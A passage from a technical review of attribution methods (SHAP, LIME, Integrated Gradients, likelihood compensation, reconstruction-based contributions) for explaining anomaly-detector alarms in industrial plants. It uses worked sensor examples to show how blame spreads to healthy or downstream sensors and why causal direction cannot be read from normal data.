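The error multiplies every slope by the same number. This can flip all the signs, but for LIME with a small neighbourhood or a saliency map, the ranking by size stays the same unless the error is exactly zero, which makes every slope zero. With Integrated Gradients, the ranking can change because the error varies along the path. Take $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, a zero baseline and a reading of (1, 1), for which the prediction is 2. If $y$ is 0, the shares of the squared error are 1.7 for $x_1$ and 2.3 for $x_2$. If $y$ is 10, they are −18.3 and −17.7, so $x_1$ now has the larger share in size.

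With several predicted sensors, the local ranking can change too:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = 2\sum_j \big(f_j(x) - y_j\big)\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

In the total squared error, each sensor's error weights the slopes of that sensor's prediction. Suppose a model predicts one sensor as $3a + b$ and another as $a + 3b$. If the first prediction is too high by 1 and the second is exact, the slopes of this error are 6 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. If only the second is too high by 1, they are 2 and 6.

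An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and tries to reconstruct them, is even further from the theorem's setting. Each input is also the value the network has to match, so changing a reading changes the target as well as the reconstruction. The same is true of the two-sensor detector, which uses X and Y as inputs and also checks them. Raising Y from 3 to 4 changes X's Integrated Gradients share from 2 to 0 and Y's from 3 to 8.

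| Quantity explained | Can the measured value change the ranking by size? |
|---|---|
| A prediction, or its signed error | No |
| One squared error | Not with local slopes; it can with Integrated Gradients or SHAP |
| Sum of squared errors over several sensors | Yes |
| Total reconstruction error of an autoencoder | Yes, and each sensor's own error enters directly |

The theorem covers the LIME, SHAP and LEMNA rankings by Fung and colleagues, which explain a single sensor's output, if that output is a forecast from past readings. The error is then used only to choose which sensor to explain. An attack can still affect the scores once it has lasted longer than a time step, because the window of past readings then contains the false values, and the scores respond to them as they would to any other change in $x$. The theorem doesn't cover the study's Integrated Gradients and saliency-map rankings,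 which explain the total error.

Autoencoder studies also differ in whether they explain the prediction or its error. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) applies SHAP directly to the reconstruction error of a detector for computer networks. The base value was 0.025, and the error was 0.731 for one attack and 0.01 for one normal record, so the SHAP values had to sum to about 0.71 for the attack and −0.015 for the normal record. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, instead explain the reconstructed value of each badly reconstructed feature, leaving that feature out of the inputs. They then use the sign of the error, but not its size, to label the inputs. If the true value is above the reconstruction, inputs that pull the reconstruction down count as "contributing" to the anomaly and inputs that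 push it up count as "offsetting" it.

Explaining the summed error can help identify which variable is wrong. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, tested this on specifications of 387 cars, using principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method of compression and reconstruction. He trained it on 300 cars. For each of the other 87, he replaced one of the 11 features at a time with the highest value in the test set, which made 957 trials. Conditional Shapley values of the summed error ranked the altered feature first in 48.4 percent of trials, compared with 31.6 percent for raw-error ranking and 9 percent for a random guess. The theorem therefore rules out one common way of using Shapley values for anomalies, but doesn't prove that they can't help.

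### Likelihood compensation

For models that do predict a separate $y$, Idé and Abe propose to measure the deviation "horizontally". Instead of asking how far the measured $y$ lies from the prediction, they ask how far the inputs would have to move for the model to predict the measured $y$. The answer is a correction $\delta_i$ for each input, which they call the likelihood compensation because it restores the likelihood that the reading lost by being anomalous:

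$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\left\{\frac{[y - f(x+\delta)]^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \nu\sum_i|\delta_i|\right\}$$

The first term is the remaining error, measured against the normal variance $\sigma^2$ of the model's errors. The other two penalise large corrections. The $\nu$ term also sets small corrections to exactly zero, which keeps the list short, and the $\lambda$ term makes the method less likely to pick one of several correlated inputs more or less at random.

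The computation needs neither the model's internals nor its training data:

1. Start with corrections close to zero.
2. Query the model at slightly different inputs to estimate its slopes at the corrected reading.
3. Move the corrections in the direction that reduces the error, then shrink them and set the smallest to zero.
4. Repeat until the corrections settle.

When the two-sensor model predicts Y from X, the variance is 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.1$, the correction to X is $(1 - 0.1)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.6$, which means X was a bit too low for a Y of 3. If Y had been 1 instead, the correction would have been −0.6. Integrated Gradients attributes 2 to X in both cases.

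Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, ran a similar check on a surface with a peak in the middle and a shallow trough around it. They placed a test point on the slope, at $x_1 = 1$, and gave it a measured value of 0.2, which is above the surface, and then 0, which is below it. LIME's score was −0.29 both times, and Shapley values did not distinguish the two cases either. The surface reaches 0.2 at about $x_1 = 0.66$ and 0 at about 1.41, so the correction to $x_1$ needed to match the measured value is negative in the first case and positive in the second.

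The gain is harder to judge on real data. Idé and Abe trained models on two datasets of house prices and one of diabetes patients, picked the five strongest outliers in each, and compared the other methods' scores with those from likelihood compensation. On average, the top quarter of inputs overlapped with that of likelihood compensation by 80 to 100 percent for LIME and 67 to 80 percent for Shapley values, depending on the dataset. The signs of the scores agreed less well, and LIME's matched only 48 percent of the time on the Californian house prices. None of these outliers has a known cause, so the comparison measures how closely the methods agree, not how accurate they are.

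There is a simple reason for the agreement. If the model is linear with slopes $w_i$ and $\nu$ is zero, the correction works out as

$$\delta_i = w_i\,\frac{y - f(x)}{\lambda\sigma^2 + \sum_k w_k^2}$$

Each correction is LIME's slope for that input multiplied by the same number. The measured $y$ determines the direction and scale of the corrections, which are useful ("too many rooms for such a low price"). The inputs still rank by size in the same order as in LIME, and the order can differ only if the model is curved.

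Likelihood compensation has practical advantages over Shapley values. For one outlier among the Boston house prices, with 13 inputs, the exact Shapley calculation took about an hour on a laptop, while likelihood compensation took several seconds. Shapley values also depend on the sample of normal data used. When Idé and colleagues resampled the training data, the three largest Shapley scores varied by 35.3 percent relative to their mean. A follow-up paper, *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023), computes a probability distribution for each input's score to measure the score's uncertainty.

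### The office building in India

The case study used an office building in India, where a commercial black-box model predicted power consumption from 12 weather and time inputs. Idé and colleagues first interviewed 10 professionals, whose priorities were to know how uncertain a forecast was and to diagnose past anomalies. They then analysed one month of hourly data, in which two periods stood out, 2 October and 18–20 October.

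For each day, the researchers computed one set of corrections to the model's inputs from the 24 hourly readings. The largest corrections came around Thursday 19 October, and were to the time of day and the inputs that mark a day as a Saturday or a Sunday. The model would have fitted the readings better if the day had fallen on a weekend. The 19th turned out to be a national holiday, as did 2 October. The building was probably working normally, but the model had no holiday calendar. LIME showed little beyond the regular weekly pattern. The researchers did not use Integrated Gradients or SHAP because the team had no training data and no natural baseline.

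The professionals appreciated the result, and IBM has since built the method into a product. The evidence, however, is limited to two anomalies in one building, both with the same innocent explanation.

### A cause or a repair

The correction changes the day in the model's input from Thursday to Saturday, which would make the error small. Nobody could have prevented the alarm by changing the actual day. The cause was a holiday, which was not among the inputs, so people had to infer it from the correction. A change to the input that reduces the error doesn't necessarily reverse what went wrong.

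## Causes of the alarm versus causes of the anomaly

To change Thursday to Saturday in the office building's model, somebody edits one number and runs the model again. The calendar and the building stay as they are. In their paper on feature relevance, Janzing and colleagues build their analysis of SHAP on this difference. They use separate symbols for a true feature, such as the water level in a tank, and for the input, which is the number the algorithm receives. The two normally agree, but one can change the input without touching the tank:

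```
tank level ──────► input 1 ──┐
    │                        ├──► anomaly score
    ▼                        │
pump speed ──────► input 2 ──┘
```

The arrow from tank level to pump speed represents a physical effect in the plant, while the arrows into the anomaly score represent the computer's calculation. Overwriting input 1 removes only the arrow from the tank to that input, so the score changes but the pump does not react.

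### Intervening on the detector

The Shapley formula needs to know what the score would be with only some of the readings. Janzing and colleagues treat this as an intervention on the inputs. If one sets the inputs in a set $S$ to their observed values and lets the others vary as they normally do, the expected score is

$$E[s \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[s(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the remaining inputs with their normal joint distribution. The right-hand side is exactly how marginal Shapley values fill in left-out readings. These values are therefore averages of real causal effects, and the only causal knowledge they require is that a detector's inputs determine its output. Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that they assume nothing about how the true features affect each other.

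In the two-sensor example, setting the detector's X input to 2 and drawing Y from normal recordings gives an average score of 10. Forcing the real X to 2 can give a different result. If X causes Y, Y rises too and the average score is only 5. If Y causes X, Y doesn't react and the average is 10. The marginal calculation's answer of 10 is therefore correct for the detector in both cases, but correct for the plant only if Y causes X.

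Readers of attribution scores often miss the difference between what caused the alarm and what caused the anomaly. Sarpong and Commey list claims from applied papers, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's attribution score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. No standard attribution method supports either claim without strong assumptions about how the data were generated.

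### An input the model never uses

Janzing and colleagues argue that conditional Shapley values fail even as explanations of the model. Their example is a function of two inputs that ignores the second one, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In plant terms, $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be the states of two pumps (0 for off, 1 for on) that always run together and are on half the time. With both pumps on, the calculation is:

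| Inputs known | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only pump 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only pump 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of pump 1** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Share of pump 2** | 1/4 | 0 |

The difference is in the third row. Pump 1 is always on when pump 2 is, so learning that pump 2 is on raises the conditional expectation from 1/2 to 1. Pump 2 gets credit for this increase in half of the orders, although the function never uses its state.

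The same thing happens with weaker correlations. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) considers a linear model with two standardised inputs that have correlation $\rho$. If the model uses only $X_2$, with coefficient $\beta_2$, the conditional Shapley value of the unused $X_1$ is $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$. With a correlation of 0.9, a coefficient of 1 and both inputs equal to 2, the unused input gets 0.9 and the used one gets 1.1.

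Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is correct, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately make it worse. In their experiments with linear models, marginal values came closer to the correct shares. This result adds little to the argument, because they define an input's correct share as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is what the marginal formula gives for any linear model.

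### The case for indirect influence

Whether an input the model doesn't use should get credit depends on who is using the explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses redlining, where a lender's model uses a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. An auditor may want the sensitive attribute to get some credit even if changing it alone would not change the output. Similarly, if an anomaly detector ignores a pump's state but uses the flow downstream of it, an operator may want the pump to get some credit, since it may be what broke. But conditional Shapley values also credit an unused gauge further down the pipe, because it too is correlated with the flow.

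Kumar and colleagues don't side with conditional values, however, and call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". Conditional values require a separate probability distribution for every subset of inputs, so in practice somebody has to model how the inputs depend on each other. Adding a redundant input also changes the conditional shares. Suppose the plant in the two-sensor example installs a second gauge that always has the same reading as Y, and the score stays the same. The conditional share of X falls from 1.25 to 0.67, while the two Y gauges together get 2.33, up from 1.75 for Y alone. If the detector doesn't use the new gauge, marginal values would give it nothing and leave the other shares unchanged.

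Marginal values have the opposite problem because they rely on unrealistic mixed inputs, which Sundararajan and colleagues also criticised. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with inputs $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3 = X_1X_2$, just as electrical power is voltage times current. Replacing $X_3$ with a value from another recording almost always breaks this equation. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who exploited such inputs by building models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates.

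The objection is weaker in principle for an anomaly detector, because a detector is supposed to give impossible combinations high scores. In the two-sensor example, the marginal averages of 10 and 11 are sensible scores for mismatched readings. A neural network's scores for such combinations are harder to trust, because training on normal data does little to determine its scores far from those data.

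Sarpong and Commey argue that the two versions suit different questions and that papers should state which one they use. For tabular data, they suggest using the marginal version by default and also discussing the conditional one where a correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another. This gives little guidance for a plant, where physics and control programs produce most of the strong correlations.

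### Two plants with the same data

Even if the dispute were settled, an operator could not use either version to determine which component failed, because neither has the necessary information.

So far, X has caused Y in the two-sensor example. Now imagine a different plant in which Y causes X. The equations are:

- If X causes Y: X is normal with variance 1, and Y = X + N, where N has variance 1.
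- If Y causes X: Y is normal with variance 2, and X = Y/2 + M, where M has variance 1/2.

The sensors could be two thermometers on a pipe, with water flowing from X to Y in one plant and from Y to X in the other. In the plant where Y causes X, the variance of X is 2/4 + 1/2 = 1 and its covariance with Y is 2/2 = 1, the same as in the plant where X causes Y. Means, variances and the covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so the two plants produce statistically identical recordings of normal operation, however long the recordings are.

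Then both plants report X = 2 and Y = 3. To find the root cause, one asks how far each variable is from what its own causes would lead one to expect:

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Departure of X's own mechanism | 2 standard deviations | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Departure of Y's own mechanism | 1 standard deviation | 2.1 standard deviations |
| Score of 5 split by mechanism (X, Y) | 4 and 1 | 0.5 and 4.5 |
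| Main source of the anomaly | X | Y |
| Integrated Gradients (X, Y) | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Marginal SHAP (X, Y) | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Conditional SHAP (X, Y) | 1.25 and 1.75 | 1.25 and 1.75 |
| LIME, standardised slopes (X, Y) | 2 and 2.83 | 2 and 2.83 |

Each squared departure is a term in the score, which can be written as $x^2 + (y - x)^2$ if X causes Y or as $y^2/2 + 2(x - y/2)^2$ if Y causes X.

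The attributions have to be the same in both columns because an attribution method uses only the detector, the reading and, in some cases, a sample of normal data. The two plants have the same reading and identical normal data, which lead to the same detector. But the correct answers are different, so the method must be wrong in at least one plant. All four methods in the table blame Y, which is right only where Y causes X. A method that blamed X would be wrong in that plant instead. The same argument applies to raw-error ranking, likelihood compensation and any future formula that uses only these inputs, and more data or a better detector wouldn't help.

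The direction of causation also matters for repairs. Suppose X causes Y, and an operator follows the ranking and forces Y back to its normal mean of 0. X stays at 2, and the score rises from 5 to 8. Resetting X to 0 instead would lower Y to 1 and the score to 1. If Y causes X, resetting Y lowers the score to 0.5, while resetting X raises it to 9.

Janzing and colleagues use the reading X = 2, Y = 3, which comes from their paper on outliers, to show that the strongest outlier need not be the root cause. Y is further from its mean than X in standard deviations, but Y's value is not unusual given X, since noise of 1 or more occurs about 16 percent of the time. In a later version of the paper, they state that existing techniques for explaining outliers only describe correlations. Their own method, which requires a causal model, tests whether the outlier would have occurred if a variable's mechanism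 had behaved normally.

Rozenfeld considers Shapley values that count only the orders in which causes come before effects, and shows that, with two inputs, conditional Shapley values are the average of these values for X → Y and Y → X. In the example, the shares are 3 for X and 0 for Y if X causes Y, and −0.5 and 3.5 if Y causes X, so the averages are 1.25 and 1.75. The shares for each causal direction are the mechanism terms from the table, minus the average of 1 that each has in normal operation. Rozenfeld sees this averaging as equating correlation with causation and therefore prefers the marginal version. That is a good reason to reject conditional values as causal claims about the plant, but the marginal shares of 1 and 2 don't identify the source either.

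The proof relies on linear relations and Gaussian noise. With non-Gaussian noise, normal data can contain evidence of the causal direction. Algorithms such as LiNGAM search for this evidence, but SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients do not.

### What would break the tie

One piece of outside information is enough to tell the two plants apart. The simplest is physical knowledge, such as a pipe diagram that shows which way the water flows. This gives the causal direction between X and Y, and the split by mechanism can then be calculated from the normal data.

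An experiment would also work. If an operator sets X to 2, Y will settle at 2 on average if X causes Y and stay around 0 if it doesn't. Setting Y to 3 would move X to 1.5 on average if Y causes X, and not at all otherwise. Few operators would want to do this during an attack, but a plant's records may already contain deliberate changes to its settings. Recordings from several distinct operating conditions can serve a similar purpose. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) cites a method that needs at least three such conditions.

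Plants have more information about timing than about anything else. If X changed at 10:00 and Y at 10:05, Y did not cause the change in X. A recording of a real plant therefore contains more information than the two-sensor example, which has no timing. But the order is easy to lose. A slow thermometer can register a temperature change after other sensors have registered its effects, two components can react to an unrecorded cause with different delays, and a sampling interval longer than the delay makes the changes look simultaneous. An attribution method that adds up a sensor's shares over the whole window also discards the order in which the sensors changed.

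### When attribution is right anyway

The top-ranked input can still be the cause of the anomaly. The clearest case is a false reading that nothing else reacts to, for example because the attacker changes only the copy of the data sent to the detector. The anomaly is then the changed input itself. If all the other readings are at their baseline values, Integrated Gradients and single-baseline Shapley values must attribute the entire change in score to the false reading, whatever the detector.

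Even when a disturbance spreads, the root cause may be the most abnormal variable. *Root cause discovery via permutations and Cholesky decomposition* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) studies linear systems without feedback in which one variable shifts by a large amount. It proves that this variable will deviate the most, measured in standard deviations, if no effect in the system is negative or if the graph is a polytree, meaning that at most one route connects any two variables. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) similarly proves that in polytrees a small anomaly is unlikely to cause a larger one.

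Control systems often violate these conditions, because controllers exist to cancel disturbances. Suppose the demand for water has a standard deviation of 1, and a pump follows the demand with a typical error of 0.1. The tank level changes by the pump's flow minus the demand, plus noise of 0.1, so the change normally has a standard deviation of 0.14. If a fault makes the pump run too fast by 1, its flow shifts by about one standard deviation, but the change in level shifts by about seven. An operator who looks at the most abnormal variable will therefore look at the tank, although the fault is in the pump.

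A large shift in a single variable can still reveal the root cause without a causal graph. Suppose the reading is X = 20, Y = 21. If X causes Y, one mechanism is off by 20 standard deviations and the other by 1. If Y causes X, both mechanisms have failed at once, by 14.8 and 13.4 standard deviations. If we assume there is only one fault, we can conclude that X is the root cause. The original reading of X = 2, Y = 3 doesn't distinguish the two directions this way, because under either one, one mechanism is off by about two standard deviations and the other is unremarkable.

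Li and colleagues turn this into a general method, which they developed to find the defective gene in patients with rare diseases:

1. Put the variables in some order.
2. Predict each variable from those before it, and divide the prediction error by its usual size.
3. If only one error stands out, that variable is the root cause. If several do, try another order.

The true causal order always leaves only one error once the shift is large enough to drown out the noise. Li and colleagues prove that no other order can single out the wrong variable, so the root cause can be identified even when the causal order cannot. This is consistent with the example of the two plants because assuming exactly one large shift adds information.

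Schkoda and Janzing's method doesn't search through orders of the variables, and it also works in systems with feedback. It multiplies the reading by the inverse of the covariance matrix. For a detector that uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, the result is half the gradient of the score, so it is proportional to the slopes that a saliency map or an unstandardised LIME would use. They prove that after a strong shift, only the root causes and possibly their direct causes have unusual slopes, even though downstream variables may also have extreme readings.

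With the mean as baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each variable a share of the Mahalanobis score equal to its distance from the mean times half its slope, as in the formula by Mayrhofer and Filzmoser. Downstream variables have ordinary slopes, and in a system without feedback the direct causes of the faulty variable have ordinary readings, so only the root cause has both a large slope and a large distance from the mean. For X = 20 and Y = 21, Integrated Gradients gives 380 to X and 21 to Y, so the ranking is now correct if X causes Y. Marginal SHAP gives 379 and 20. Conditional SHAP also puts X first, but assigns 110 of the 399 points to Y.

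The result holds only if the score uses the true covariances, one fault dominates, and its effects spread through the same linear equations as in normal operation. A neural network's score may not behave like a Mahalanobis distance, a valve that is already fully open can't respond linearly, and some of the manipulations in SWaT are far too small to count as a strong shift. Feedback also weakens the result, because Schkoda and Janzing's shortlist then includes any direct cause of the faulty variable that the fault also affects. A tank's level controls its pump and the pump changes the level, so a fault in the pump can leave both on the list.

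## How blame spreads to correlated and downstream sensors

The easy case is one large fault in a linear plant, with a detector that uses the true covariances. In other cases, blame can reach a healthy sensor by at least five routes: inside the model, through the plant, through a common cause, among redundant sensors, or through test inputs that the plant could never produce. A real attack can involve several of these at once. The remedies differ, and a remedy for one route can make another worse.

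### A false reading spoils its neighbours' predictions

Chemical engineers ran into this problem well before anyone applied neural networks to chemical plants. Since the early 1990s, they have monitored processes with detectors based on principal component analysis. Each detector learns the few directions in which the sensors normally vary together, rebuilds each reading using only those directions, and scores it by the sum of squared errors. The engineers then look at a "contribution plot", which in its classic form is a bar chart of each sensor's squared error and is therefore equivalent to raw-error ranking.

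Two gauges on the same tank are scaled so that they normally agree, and the detector reconstructs each reading as the average of the two. If the true level is 0 and the first gauge reads 4, the average is 2 and the errors are 2 and −2. The errors are equal in size, so the faulty and healthy gauges get equal blame, and the readings alone can't show which one is wrong. If a third gauge also reads 0, the average is 4/3 and the errors are 8/3, −4/3 and −4/3. The faulty gauge now has the largest error because it disagrees with the majority.

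However, a third sensor doesn't always help. Alcala and Qin (2008) show in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* that the tallest bar can belong to a healthy sensor no matter how large the fault is. Suppose a main pipe splits into two branches whose flows vary independently and by the same amount. In standardised units, the main flow is then the sum of the branch flows divided by √2. If the meter on the second branch reads 4 too high, the errors are −1.41 for the main meter and 1 for each branch meter. The healthy main meter's squared error is twice the faulty meter's, and the ratio would be the same for a fault of 40.

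Alcala and Qin's alternative is the reconstruction-based contribution. For each sensor, it measures how far the score would fall if one corrected that sensor's reading alone to its best-fitting value. They prove that when the fault is large enough to drown out normal variation, no healthy sensor scores higher than the faulty one. But the theorem allows ties:

| Readings (faulty sensor in bold) | Squared errors | Reconstruction-based contributions | Integrated Gradients, mean baseline |
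|---|---|---|---|
| Two gauges: **4**, 0 | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 8, 0 |
| Three gauges: **4**, 0, 0 | 7.1, 1.8, 1.8 | 10.7, 2.7, 2.7 | 10.7, 0, 0 |
| Main pipe and branches: 0, 0, **4** | 2, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |

Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults, each in one of six sensors. Squared errors identified the right sensor in 78.3 percent of the detected faults, and reconstruction-based contributions did so in 90.9 percent. These rates rose to 97 and 99 percent with a combined score that also counts unusually large movements in the directions in which the data normally vary.

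The last column of the table looks perfect only because every healthy sensor is exactly at its mean. For this detector, Integrated Gradients multiplies each sensor's error by its distance from the baseline, which is zero for the healthy sensors. Suppose instead that the true tank level is −3 when the first gauge reads 4 too high. The two gauges now read 1 and −3, and the errors are still 2 and −2. Integrated Gradients gives 2 to the faulty gauge and 6 to the healthy one, because the false reading is closer to the average than the true one.

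*Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) examines all three formulas, including the one that Integrated Gradients reproduces here. It traces the smearing to the compression step, which mixes faulty and healthy readings before the detector expands them again. Sensors that were strongly correlated in the training data smear into each other most. The number of principal components also affects the smearing, although few users consider this when they read a contribution plot.

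When they simulated two faulty sensors at once, squared errors isolated the fault correctly in at most 7 percent of cases, and ranking the sensors by distance from their own means did much better than any of the three formulas. For single faults, the formulas were better only when the fault was small. The researchers therefore recommend detecting with all the sensors together and then checking each one separately, unless someone can give the principal components a physical meaning. This is sound advice for the simulated faults, which were false readings that nothing reacted to, but in the LIT-301 attack on SWaT, the same check would also flag the pump and the next tank.

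Smearing also affects neural networks. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) describes it as a problem for any fault finder based on prediction errors, and adds a penalty to the training of a recurrent neural network to reduce it. The algorithm identified the faulty sensor in 83 percent of single faults. Smearing can also undermine the common practice of applying SHAP or LIME only to the sensor with the largest error, because that sensor may be healthy. The explanation can still help locate the fault if it shows that a false input from another sensor caused the healthy sensor's prediction error.

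Shapley values of the total error smear blame less than raw errors do. When Takeishi altered the weight of a car, engine size had the largest raw error. Across all his trials with maximum values, the altered feature ranked in the top three 80.1 percent of the time by Shapley value and 60.5 percent by raw error. But Shapley values can still blame healthy sensors. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only the second. They scored each set of readings by how improbable it was in normal operation (the negative logarithm of its probability density) and flagged a sensor when its Shapley value passed a threshold. As the attack grew, the probability of flagging the healthy sensor approached one.

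If the healthy sensor reads its mean and the attacked one is $a$ standard deviations off, the Shapley values are about $0.44a^2$ for the healthy sensor and $0.94a^2$ for the attacked one, leaving out constants. The ranking is correct, but both values grow without limit as $a$ increases, so a fixed threshold eventually flags both sensors. A test on the healthy sensor's own reading would not flag it, because that reading stays at its mean.

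The Shapley value can help or hurt depending on the sign of the correlation between sensors. In *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) replaced the improbability score with ideal classifiers built with knowledge of the attack. The Shapley test made fewer errors than a test using the attacked sensor alone when the correlation was strongly positive, and more when it was strongly negative. When the sensors were independent, the two tests were identical, so the extra computation had no benefit.

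### Downstream variables really change

With smearing, the healthy sensors read correctly and only the model's expected values are wrong. In the LIT-301 attack, by contrast, the pump actually started and the level in the next tank rose. Correcting the detector's arithmetic cannot remove these changes. An operator would see more downstream components listed as the disturbance travels, which is one reason a late alarm can be harder to trace.

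A downstream variable can also be more extreme than its cause. Janzing and colleagues give the example of $Y = X^3$, where Y has no noise of its own. If X is standard normal, Y has a standard deviation of √15, or about 3.9. A reading of X = 4 is then 4 standard deviations from its mean, while Y = 64 is about 16.5 standard deviations from its mean. The ratio between the two deviations grows with the square of X, so the larger the fault, the more strongly a ranking by standard deviations favors the wrong variable.

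Janzing and colleagues attribute this to how extremeness is measured. If it is measured by how rare a value is, X and Y are equally extreme, because Y is beyond 64 exactly when X is beyond 4. More generally, they prove that when X is at least as extreme as a one-in-1,000 event, the probability that Y is as extreme as a one-in-100,000 event is at most 1 percent. The bound also holds if Y causes X, so it can't be used to tell which variable is the cause. It describes extremes that arise in normal operation, and may not hold when an attacker picks an unusually damaging value or a fault breaks the normal relations between variables, as with the pump that stopped following demand.

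Changing the anomaly score doesn't fix the detector either. A linear model fitted to normal data from this system predicts that Y will be 3X, with a typical error of 2.4. At X = 4, it predicts 12, but Y is 64. That error is more than 21 times the usual size, so ranking sensors by raw error puts the blame on Y. Integrated Gradients on the matching Mahalanobis score, with the mean as baseline, gives −88 to X and 555 to Y. The result that a strong shift makes this method reliable requires linear effects. A neural network could learn the cubic curve, but it would have almost no data around X = 4, because only about one normal reading in 16,000 is that far from the mean.

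Faults often spread both through the plant and inside the model. *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, simulates an upstream sensor that drifts, sticks or saturates. It passes the error on to downstream variables with set strengths and delays, then tests whether a model that combines many channels keeps the fault contained or spreads it further into its forecasts.

Raw errors can remain useful despite physical spread if the model has learned the plant's responses, because an expected response produces only a small error. Physical spread most distorts rankings by distance from the mean, including the sensor-by-sensor check that works so well against smearing. Judging each variable against its own causes, as in conditional outlier scoring, addresses the problem directly but requires a causal graph.

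### Operating modes as a common cause

A common cause can be a plant's operating mode as well as a single component, like the pump that drove both a flow meter and a pressure gauge. In *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) give the example of a water plant that switches between modes such as normal flow, cleaning and backwash (running water backwards through a filter to clean it). Each mode changes both flow and pressure, so a detector trained on several modes will use either measurement to predict the other.

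Suppose that flow and pressure both average −2 in normal flow and 2 in backwash, that the plant spends half its time in each, and that within a mode the two vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Over the whole recording, their correlation is 0.8. A linear detector that doesn't know the mode predicts each as 0.8 times the other. Now an attacker raises the pressure reading from −2 to 2 during normal flow:

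| | Error at the flow meter | Error at the pressure gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Detector without the mode | −3.6 | 3.6 |
| Detector with the mode | 0 | 4 |

Without the mode as an input, blame is tied between the flow and pressure sensors, as it was between the two tank gauges, although no pipe or control rule connects flow to pressure in this example. With the mode as an input, the detector predicts −2 for both sensors and flags only the pressure gauge.

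The correlation between two sensors within each mode can even be the reverse of their overall correlation, which is a case of Simpson's paradox. At a fixed pump speed, more flow usually means less pressure, but a mode that runs more pumps can raise both. An operator who relied on the overall correlation would wrongly expect pressure to rise with flow at a fixed pump speed. *Causality-informed Anomaly Detection in Partially Observable Sensor Networks* (Xiao, Shen and Yue, 2025) describes a similar problem in manufacturing. In one kind of printer, higher temperatures go with wider printed lines because the applied voltage drives both, so heating the printer won't widen the lines.

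If the mode itself is unusual, such as an unscheduled cleaning, many sensors change at once and none of them is the cause. The ranking then resembles the one for the Indian office building, where the cause was a holiday that was not in the model's inputs. Raw-error ranking and conditional SHAP are particularly prone to this problem because both rely on the learned correlation. The remedy is to record the mode and either include it in the detector's inputs or train a separate detector for each mode. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline from the same mode should also help.

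### Redundant sensors share the credit

A plant may measure an important quantity with several sensors. This helps the detector find a single false reading, as with the three gauges, but it can hide a real change in the quantity. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that conditional SHAP, which credits even inputs the model doesn't use, divides credit equally among inputs that carry the same information, so each of $m$ such inputs gets $1/m$ of it. The proof concerns features of executable files, many of which repeat each other, but the same algebra applies to sensors.

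Suppose a high tank level adds 12 points to the anomaly score and an unrelated pump adds 5. The level ranks first if it has one gauge, but with four identical gauges, each gets 3 points and the pump ranks first. An operator who inspects only the top-ranked component would check the pump, although the level accounts for more than twice as much of the score.

The shares from marginal SHAP can be arbitrary in a different way. A network trained on four identical inputs can spread its weight over them in any proportion, because every proportion gives the same predictions on normal data. The shares reflect whatever proportion training happened to produce, so retraining the network can change the ranking.

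The simplest remedy is to treat the four gauges as one player in the Shapley calculation, and look at them individually only if they disagree. Somebody has to decide which sensors belong together, which is harder when two sensors have a correlation of 0.9 than when they are identical. Frye and others propose using Shapley values that count only the orders in which causes are added before their effects, so that a variable that merely copies its cause gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that this makes the result sensitive to how much causal knowledge the user supplies.

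### Interactions between sensors and actuators

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* that a list with one score per component is unsuitable for a water plant. A running pump and a low tank level may each be normal alone but abnormal together. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA give each component its own score and don't show which combination caused the anomaly.

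Their alternative is a factorization machine (FM), a model that comes from recommendation systems. It works much like LIME, but the fitted model also has a term for every pair of inputs:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Each input $i$ has a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ of 10 numbers, and the strength of a pair is the inner product of its two vectors. For 51 inputs, this takes 510 numbers instead of 1,275 pair coefficients. To compare the method with the others, the researchers add each input's pair terms to its own weight, which produces a ranking of individual inputs.

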